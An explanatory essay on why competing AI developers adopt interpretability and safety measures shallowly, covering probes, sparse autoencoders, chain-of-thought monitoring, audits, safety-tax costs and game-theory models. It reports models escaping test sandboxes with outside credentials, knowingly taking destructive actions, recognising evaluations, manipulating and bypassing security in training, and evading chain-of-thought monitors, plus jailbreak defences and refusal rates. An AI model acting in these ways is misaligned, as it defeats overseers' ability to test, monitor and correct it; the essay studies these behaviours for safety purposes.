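# How competition between AI developers affects the adoption of interpretability and other safety measures

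## Interpretability, other safety measures and what adopting them involves

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. These developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also research how to make such models safe, and some of their leaders publicly argue for particular safety measures. One such measure is interpretability, a family of methods for finding out from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work. He also predicted that if the United States and China reached such systems at the same time, geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Why might a developer not use a safety measure it says it values?

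Adopting a safety measure means regularly using it in decisions about training, release or deployment. A company can publish a great deal of research on a measure without adopting it in this sense. Competition may discourage adoption because a measure can take time, reduce capability or drive away customers, and a developer that adopts it alone faces disadvantages that its rivals avoid.

### The measures at stake

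A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of calculation and predicts the next piece of text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The rules that govern activations emerge from training rather than being written by a programmer, so nobody can find the reason for an answer by reading the code.

Most artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, partly separates these concepts. It rewrites each list of activations *h* as a sum, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are fixed patterns from a very large dictionary and nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any given text. Each pattern is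 a candidate "feature", and its *f* measures how active the feature is. Researchers work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. They can also turn it up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, as Amodei recounts, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Features that act on one another form a circuit. When a model Anthropic studied was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activated and triggered a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" together then led to "Austin". Tracing a circuit shows the intermediate steps behind an answer as well as the concepts involved.

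A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that it is being tested. They record activations *h* from transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, is high for tests and low for ordinary use. Running the probe takes very little computation, since the model has already produced the activations. But a probe detects only what its makers thought to look for, and it may have picked up an accidental difference between the two sets of transcripts, such as their formatting.

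Some evidence about a model's reasoning needs no such decoding. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought, text it writes while working towards an answer, which a person or a second model can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that misbehaving models often write their intentions in plain words, such as "Let's hack". The paper also gives a structural reason to expect this. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information within a single step moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Shorter reasoning can stay in the activations, and the text may omit the incriminating part. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from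 the chain of thought what the model is doing.

Developers test a model's behaviour before release. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, so part of the drop could come from the model recognising tests better. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

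The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluation is looking for. Those models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

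The last measure, delaying a release, requires no special tool. A developer that finishes a model in March and finds that it escapes its sandbox too often can hold it back until May and retrain it. A developer can also delay in part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while only a small number of vetted partners received Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model.)

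### The limits of present interpretability

These tools are still far from giving a full reading of a model. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small one might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had identified about 3% of the features at most. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of an expected total in the millions. He bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, though Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A few months later, Korbak and colleagues judged that reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents would require further research breakthroughs. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, in which the Federation of American Scientists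 argues for public funding, acknowledges that the field has attracted some scepticism and that a safety strategy needs many other components. Anthropic has since included internal analysis in its release documents, so the tools clearly have some use. But finding signs of a particular problem is much easier than certifying that a model has none, and no developer has a method of certification ready to adopt. The tools' immaturity is therefore a serious alternative to competition as an explanation for low uptake.

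### Four levels of adoption

A statement that a company "uses interpretability" can mean several things, because a developer can take up the same measure to very different depths.

The shallowest level is research. In an exercise that Amodei describes, a "red team" at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in a task, and several "blue teams" had to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but no product depended on the result. The Mythos 5 system card reports more recent research, in which Anthropic measured "grader awareness", or how strongly the model internally represents that something will score its work. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. The researchers also steered the model against this representation, which changed how it communicated in coding tasks.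 Such findings improve understanding of a model, and they become adoption when someone changes a training run or a release because of them.

Using interpretability in a pre-release audit ties it to the decision about releasing a model. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests could not easily have shown whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly crossed a line, and the two call for different remedies. The audit also examined whether the model was aware of being evaluated without saying so in its written reasoning. Outside testers took part as well, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

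It is debatable how much such audits bind a developer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about whether the newer model had crossed its danger thresholds, and inferred from METR's report that METR could run few tests. His question is useful for judging any claim of adoption, because an audit that could never delay or alter a release is closer to research than to a safety measure. There is some evidence that Anthropic revises its assessments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but it still released the model. A LessWrong essay, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises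 the separate concern that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

In continuous use, a safety measure keeps running after the model is released. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs, and work on frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would still block some benign requests. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. These classifiers detect topics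 and do not explain the model's behaviour, so a developer can fully adopt a safety measure at this level without using interpretability.

Continuous use can also start before release. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour at each step to help decide whether to continue or modify training. Anthropic has used internal features at the same stage. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated process that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. The flagged episodes included strategic manipulation and attempts to bypass security. In one case, a feature researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label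 is a human interpretation of the texts that activate the feature and does not establish that the model felt anything, but it gave reviewers a reason to look at that transcript.

The deepest level consists of design choices that keep a model inspectable, and Korbak and colleagues suggest several. A developer could decline an architecture that reasons in numbers instead of words, or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) if later training has made the reasoning harder to monitor. It could also avoid rewarding the chain of thought for looking good, since a model trained that way may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, mentions a practice of not training on the chain of thought.

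To make choices like these, a developer needs to know how monitorable its models are, and by 2026 developers had begun to publish measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability. It covers ordinary and adversarial conditions, including how far the model can control its chain of thought and whether it can evade a monitor, and includes an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Measuring monitorability does not by itself preserve it. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

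Unlike measures at the other levels, design choices are hard to change after training. A developer can audit a finished model or add a classifier to it, but cannot change its architecture without retraining it. Keeping a model's reasoning readable is also not always the safer choice. Korbak and colleagues allow that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if directly supervising the model's reasoning greatly improved its behaviour.

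### Externalities and equilibria

Two concepts from economics and game theory help explain why a developer might adopt a safety measure only shallowly even when it would like all developers to adopt it more deeply. One is the externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others. Suppose a developer spends six weeks on an audit and finds a flaw that would have led its model to attack outside computer systems. The developer pays for the audit, but much of the benefit goes to the owners of those systems and to rival developers, who escape the public reaction to an attack. A company that weighs only its own gains will therefore audit less than everyone affected would want, even if it has no competitors. Some of the benefit does return to the developer, and the larger this return, the less the externality matters. Amodei, for example, expected interpretability to win business in industries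 where explaining decisions is especially valuable, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations.

Competition can also keep developers from adopting a safety measure that they would all prefer everyone to adopt. Two developers might both prefer that each carried out the six-week audit. But if each would lose more in customers by waiting alone than the audit is worth to it, skipping the audit is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its own choice alone. They can get out of this situation by changing course together, or if something changes what each stands to gain or lose. Whether auditing would also be stable once both had begun depends on how much a developer could gain by quietly dropping the audit while its rival kept going, and so on what the audit costs.

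## What a safety measure costs the developer who adopts it

A developer who holds back a finished model for a six-week audit pays the auditors' salaries, earns nothing from the model during those weeks, and may have to make it less capable to fix what the auditors find. A safety measure's "safety tax" is the total money, time and capability that a developer gives up by adopting it.

The term "safety tax" grew out of "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the older term to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues on whether models with safety training are weaker than models without it. Many researchers still use "safety tax" to mean only lost capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complicated a technique is to implement, and argues that developers are more likely to use techniques with a low tax. That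 is reasonable, but the paper did not study developers' decisions. Companies also have several other costs to consider.

| Part of the tax | Example | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Running a second model to check each request | With every request |
| Response time | Holding back an answer until a check finishes | With every request |
| Lost capability | Weaker reasoning after safety training, or refusals of harmless requests | As long as the model is in use |
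| Delay | Auditing a finished model for six weeks | Once per model |
| Staff | Engineers who build a tool, reviewers who read what it flags | Once for building, continuously for reviewing |
| Exposure of trade secrets | Outside auditors who learn how the developer trains its models | Once, but the developer cannot undo it |

One-off costs matter more when models are on sale for a short time. If a measure costs *F* to set up for each model and *r* a month to run, and the model stays on sale for *T* months, the monthly cost is *r* + *F*/*T*. A hypothetical set-up cost of $6 million adds $500,000 a month over twelve months, but $2 million a month over three. Competition that makes developers replace their models faster can therefore raise the safety tax even if the prices of audits and computing don't rise.

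### Lost capability

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the narrower tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding, after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero. A model whose score falls from 80 to 76 has a tax of four points.

Several experiments have found that safety training can reduce a model's capabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the better the safety results, the more general capability the model lost. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss of capability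 that "inevitably" follows from safety training.

The evidence does not show that making a model safer must make it less useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of the trade-off between safety and usefulness measure different things under particular training methods, and recommends measuring both together instead of assuming a loss. The size of the loss depends on the technique. Researchers have reduced it by merging models, by freezing the parameters most important for reasoning and by training on shorter examples of safety reasoning, although a survey of trustworthiness notes that a slight loss remained in earlier work. The method in *Alignment Pretraining*, which adds synthetic data to a model's existing training mix, appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

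Most of these experiments concern training that changes the model, whereas interpretability can often be used without changing it. Adding a probe cannot make the model worse at mathematics, though it can make the product less useful if it triggers refusals of harmless requests.

Keeping a model's chain of thought readable can also reduce its capability. The monitorability tax is the part of the safety tax that comes from this readability requirement. Suppose a developer could build a model that reasons in numbers and solves 80% of a set of tasks, but instead builds one that reasons in words and solves 77%. In this hypothetical case, the monitorability tax is three percentage points. Returning to an earlier checkpoint to keep the reasoning readable would also waste the computation done since then.

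Sometimes a model becomes easier to monitor without extra effort from the developer. Researchers had reported that monitorability improves early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this across model families and training domains and found that the improvement was not universal. It depended strongly on the training data, and the data's diversity was critical. A developer with suitable data may therefore gain some monitorability without changing anything, but others would have to change their data to get the same benefit.

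### The running cost of probes

Activation probes have some of the best-documented costs of any interpretability-based measure, because two developers have described using them in production. Anthropic's figures come from its defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. The first version used separate classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, acknowledge that such costs made the system less viable to deploy.

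The team's first improvement, a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt, needed about 50% more computation than the older system. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the larger one. The smaller classifier used about one third as much computation per exchange as the larger one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The average computation per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times that of the larger classifier, and the smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of it.

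A probe nearly eliminates that 77%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Running a separate model, even one with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. In the final system, a probe screened all traffic and passed on about 5.5%, which lowers the average to roughly 0.055 units. That is an eighth of the previous figure, the same reduction the researchers report.

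Anthropic tested the system in a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run. For a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, cutting the added computation from 23.7% to 1% would reduce the safeguard's annual cost from $237 million to $10 million.

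Whether refusals fell, and by how much, depends on the comparison. The new system refused 0.05% of production queries, against the 0.38% reported for the original. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in their paper, the older design refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Much of the improvement over the original figure therefore came before the probe, and the new system, which used the least compute, refused slightly more queries than the intermediate designs.

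The system also had one-off costs. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. Even at an assumed rate of $500 an hour, that time would cost less than $900,000, far below the annual saving in the example above. The probe also works on the activations of only one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model it wants to protect.

Google DeepMind found similar savings in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving the original model. The best probes performed about as well as prompted language models, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe first and sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using Flash for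 everything, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Making the probes dependable took more work. One common design trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Training it on long prompts reduced this to about 1% but multiplied the training cost by 22. The team instead found a design that needed only short training examples and missed 3%. The same probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, so a probe that costs little to run does not necessarily protect well.

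When deciding how readily a probe should raise an alarm, the team also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, partly because real attacks are very rare. A developer that worries about annoying customers with false alarms can adopt a safeguard but set it to catch fewer attacks.

Developers reported both sets of figures about their own systems, and both concern misuse by customers. We can infer little from them about the cost of tracing a model's circuits or auditing its objectives, which takes much more skilled labour. But they show that researchers can cut a safety tax sharply within about a year, so a measure that is too expensive today may become affordable.

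### What the developer gets back

A safety measure also brings private benefits. If a developer uses interpretability to find out why its model keeps deleting users' files, it can fix the fault and sell a better product. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a better understanding of how models store knowledge could let developers replace outdated facts or remove memorised secrets with less of the damage to performance that current editing methods often cause. These benefits go to the developer and its customers, unlike the reduction in risk, which everyone shares.

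Access to new markets could be the largest benefit to the developer. Amodei claims that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He also said that competitors who don't want Anthropic to win business through interpretability should invest in it themselves. If he is right, competition should encourage at least some adoption of interpretability.

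The claim is plausible, but it depends on three assumptions that need separate evidence. The first is that opacity is what stops customers from buying. In Amodei's financial example, the underlying problem is unreliability, which a developer might also reduce through better testing or by limiting what the model may do. The second is that interpretability provides the assurance customers need. In mortgage assessment, for instance, a regulator may not accept a partial map of a model's features as an explanation. The third is that the developer earns enough from the new customers to cover its costs.

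The Federation's memo offers some support for the first step. It cites the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, which warned in 2021 that leaders would not adopt unreliable or unpredictable AI systems. That forecast does not show that customers would pay for interpretability. The memo also recommends that federal agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI, but notes that developers' interpretability efforts are currently difficult to rank. Buyers will struggle to pay more for interpretability if they cannot tell which model is more interpretable. Amodei's argument gives a good reason to expect some commercial return, but neither he nor the Federation shows how large it is.

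### When adoption pays

These costs and benefits can be put into one condition. A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt a measure if

*B* + *sH* > *C* + *L*

Here *B* is the private gain, such as better debugging and new customers. *H* is the total expected harm the measure prevents, and *s* is the share of that harm that would have fallen on the developer, for example through lawsuits or lost trust. *C* is the direct cost. *L* is the expected loss of position, which is the chance that the measure causes the developer to fall behind a rival, multiplied by the resulting loss.

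Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-week audit brings the developer $10 million in private gains and averts $400 million in expected harm. The developer would have borne 5% of that harm, or $20 million, so its total benefit from the audit is $30 million. The audit costs $12 million directly. A developer with no close competitor has little competitive position to lose, so the benefit exceeds the cost and it carries out the audit.

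If a rival is about to release a similar model, and waiting six weeks creates a 20% chance of losing customers worth $150 million, *L* is $30 million. The right side rises to $42 million, and the developer skips the audit even though it would still avert $400 million in harm. The developer would carry it out only if the chance of losing those customers were below 12%, because 12% of $150 million is the $18 million left over after the direct cost.

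If the rival also waited six weeks, the chance might fall to 4%. *L* would then be $6 million, and the audit would again be worth its cost. Each developer's decision can therefore depend on what it expects the other to do, and different numbers produce different kinds of game.

Competition mainly changes *L*, but it can also affect the other terms. It may raise *B* if customers can see which developer is more careful and choose it for that reason. It can lower *H* if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, since one company's caution then prevents less harm. The externality described earlier comes from *s* and remains even when *L* is zero.

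The condition also helps explain why developers may readily adopt some measures and neglect others. A probe that adds about 1% to computing costs and does not delay a release has a small *C* and a small *L*, so a developer has little reason to reject it even under strong competition. A long audit has a large *L* whenever rivals are close, which its price alone would not show.

### When interpretability speeds up capability research

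Some safety measures could have a negative tax, meaning that they save the developer more than they cost, even before counting the harm they avert. Anthropic's probes, which build on its interpretability research, come close. They cost much less than an older safeguard, but they still add about 1% to the developer's computing costs compared with having no safeguard.

Interpretability would have a negative tax if understanding a model helped its developer build a more capable one. For example, an engineer who can see why a model fails at long calculations may find a way to train a better successor. In the formula, this gain increases *B* and may turn the loss of position into an advantage. Competition would then push developers to adopt interpretability.

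An interpretability tool that also helps developers build more capable models would not necessarily make the world safer. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and a tool that speeds up both may leave the gap between them unchanged or even widen it. The developer would also have a reason to keep its best methods secret, which would stop others from using them for safety. How serious these problems are depends on how much the tool contributes to interpretability and how much to capabilities. A probe for detecting cyberattacks probably does little to improve the next model, but a detailed account of how a model learns to reason could improve it a great deal.

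### Research that rivals use for free

Secrecy matters because any developer can use published safety research. In 2025, Anthropic described how to reuse a model's own computations to detect harmful content. Its best method added about one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%, though Anthropic cautioned that the method still needed testing against attackers who adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used a probe design from this work as one of their starting points, and presented their experience as a case study for other developers that want to use probes.

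The published research saved the DeepMind team from having to discover the basic method, but the team still had to make it work for Gemini. When the team tested Anthropic's design on its own data, the probe wrongly flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The team had to develop new designs, collect examples and fit the probes into Google's systems.

A developer that expects rivals to freely use its discoveries has less reason to pay for the research, since it bears the whole cost and gains no lead. But once someone has published a method, every other developer's *C* falls and adoption becomes more likely. Keeping the method secret would protect the incentive to do research but make it harder for others to adopt the results. Developers do publish some of this work despite the incentive to hold back, perhaps because they value the reputation it brings or want their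 rivals to be safer.

Too little research and too little adoption are therefore different problems. The Federation of American Scientists argues for public funding partly because companies may neglect research that brings no immediate commercial return. It separately suggests tax credits for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. More research can help when a tool does not work or costs too much. It helps much less when a developer already has a working audit but skips it because a rival is about to release a model, since the obstacle is then *L*.

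---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out S9, and with it the measurement of the monitorability tax that you asked for. The research tool had refused the study's paper as "not to be used", and S9 reports the same study. If the bar covers only that copy, the measurement belongs under "Lost capability".*

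## Races, multipolar traps and coordination failures told apart

People use "the AI race" for two situations that need different remedies. In one, a developer skips an audit because it expects its rival to skip one too, and good evidence that the rival will carry out its audit could change the developer's mind. In the other, a developer would skip the audit whatever its rival did, and the same evidence would only make it more confident of getting ahead.

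### Four terms for competition

In an arms race, each side builds up its strength because the other side is doing so. The term comes from military competition between states, and its distinctive feature is that relative strength matters, so a country that doubles its arsenal gains little if its opponent does the same. Companies more often compete in what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls a technological race, where the largest reward goes to whoever develops the technology first. Such a race may also continue indefinitely, with companies competing to stay ahead. Racing does not have to make products less safe. For example, two developers could race to build the most capable model while both audit every release.

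A race to the bottom is a competition that drives down a standard. One developer cuts its safety work to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs to avoid falling behind. In the worst case, according to Askell and colleagues, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth it even for the winner. They also ask why this does not happen in every industry where speed is an advantage, such as pharmaceuticals. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures, which keeps competition from pushing safety standards very low.

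In a multipolar trap, competition makes many parties give up something they all value, and none can stop alone. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* gives the example of a thousand fish farms sharing a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month from a clean lake, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else drops to $699. The others have the same reason to stop filtering, and if they all do, they all earn nothing again.

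This term also implies many parties and a threat to their survival. No two farmers can save the lake by making a deal, and in a real market the farms that kept filtering could be the first to go bankrupt. An authority could force everyone to filter, but that has its own dangers. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces a passage in which Alexander describes a tradeoff between "discoordination and tyranny".

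A coordination failure, in the narrow sense, happens when parties settle on a bad outcome because they don't expect each other to choose a better one that would also be stable. For example, two developers who don't want to take advantage of each other might each be willing to audit if the other did, but both skip the audit because neither is sure the other will do one.

Many writers use the term more loosely, for any failure to reach an outcome that everyone prefers. Askell and colleagues use "collective action problem" in a similarly broad way. The philosopher Jon Elster had earlier defined such a problem as one in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party does better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so their term covers developers who distrust each other as well as developers who would exploit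 each other.

### Two developers and one safety measure

Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt a safety measure. The table gives one developer's payoffs (higher is better), and its rival's payoffs mirror them. The two games differ only in what a developer gets by skipping the measure while its rival adopts it.

| Developer's choice | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt (either game) | 3 | 0 |
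| Skip (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Skip (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If the rival adopts a safety measure, a developer gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by adopting it. If the rival skips it, the developer gets 1 by skipping and 0 by adopting. Both developers therefore skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both adopted. A believable promise from the rival to adopt does not help, because the developer still gains by skipping. The thousand fish farmers have the same problem, because each gains $299 by switching off his filter, however many others have already done so.

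Now suppose that skipping alone pays only 2, perhaps because customers avoid a developer that skipped an audit its rival carried out. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Both adopting is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both skipping. If the developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

- Adopt: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
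- Skip: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Adopting has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2. At exactly one half, both choices have an expected payoff of 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for adopting and 1 + 3*p* for skipping, so skipping has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p*.

The hypothetical six-week audit costed earlier has the structure of an assurance game. Auditing left the developer $12 million better off than skipping the audit if its rival also waited, and $12 million worse off if the rival went ahead. The developer should therefore audit if 12*p* > 12(1 − *p*), so *p* must again exceed one half.

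Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues note. Suppose there is a 50% chance after each release that the developers will face the same choice again, so they face it twice on average. Each developer can always skip, or it can follow a conditional plan of adopting until its rival skips and skipping from then on. Two developers that follow the conditional plan expect 3 × 2 = 6 each, and two that always skip expect 2 each. If one always skips and the other follows the conditional plan, the first gets 4 and then expects 1 more, for a total of 5, while the second gets 0 and then expects 1. The conditional plan is now better if the rival follows it too (6 against 5) and worse if the rival always skips (1 against 2), so a developer does better on average by following it when the chance that its rival will do the same is above one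 half.

This works only if developers can see whether their rivals have skipped safety measures, and if the developers will face the same choice again. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the situation more like a game that developers play once.

### Which game developers are in

In Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces an account by the writer Robert Wright, gives his answer as "I think so". Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

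Nobody asked Amodei about a pause when he spoke with Hassabis in a different session. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought AI might match humans at everything within one or two years and wished Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years were right. He said developers could not simply slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

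The World Economic Forum's transcript and a second one, published by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*, show Hassabis saying of a slower pace, "I would prefer that". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of competition over a dangerous technology, attribute the line to Amodei, which makes his position sound closer to Hassabis's. In that session Amodei wished for more time but did not say he would pause if everyone else did.

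Transformer says the executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. Those preferences fit an assurance game just as well. In both games, a developer prefers joint adoption to joint skipping (3 against 1) and would rather skip than adopt alone (1 against 0). The games differ in whether a developer would keep going after its rival had stopped. Chang came close to asking this, and Hassabis's answer, taken literally, suggests an assurance game. Amodei seems to distinguish competition with Google DeepMind, which the companies could resolve themselves, from competition with China, which he does not trust to keep an agreement.

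Wright called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to agree to a pause soon. The payoffs give another reason to be cautious about such statements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that plans to skip gets 4 instead of 1 if it can persuade its rival to adopt. Even in the assurance game, it gets 2 instead of 1. A developer therefore has a reason to encourage its rivals to slow down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself.

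Hassabis has been consistent. Before Davos he told Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". But he gives nothing up by saying this, however often he repeats it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, Wright similarly complains that Anthropic acknowledged in a paper that a slowdown might be needed, but proposed only to start studying what a pause would take. His host argued on Anthropic's behalf that a lead could give a developer perhaps three to six months for safety work at a critical moment, but Wright was not convinced. A developer that believes this argument could keep racing and still be sincere in saying that a slowdown might be needed, so its conduct is hard to interpret too. It could give stronger evidence of its sincerity by making a sacrifice, such as delaying a training run and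 letting outsiders verify the delay.

No single game describes all developers and all measures. A cheap probe may be worth adopting whatever a rival does, in which case there is no dilemma. Whether a developer would accept a long delay depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profits, but when the risk is high it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

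Two developers with similar products could therefore face different payoffs because they disagree about the risk. Suppose one has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the other those of the assurance game. The first skips whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it skips too, because adopting alone would give it a payoff of 0. One developer of the first kind can thus be enough to prevent joint adoption, even if its rival wants it.

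### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, identify five factors that favour cooperation. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both adopt, *b* when it adopts alone, *c* when it skips alone and *d* when both skip. Adopting is rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

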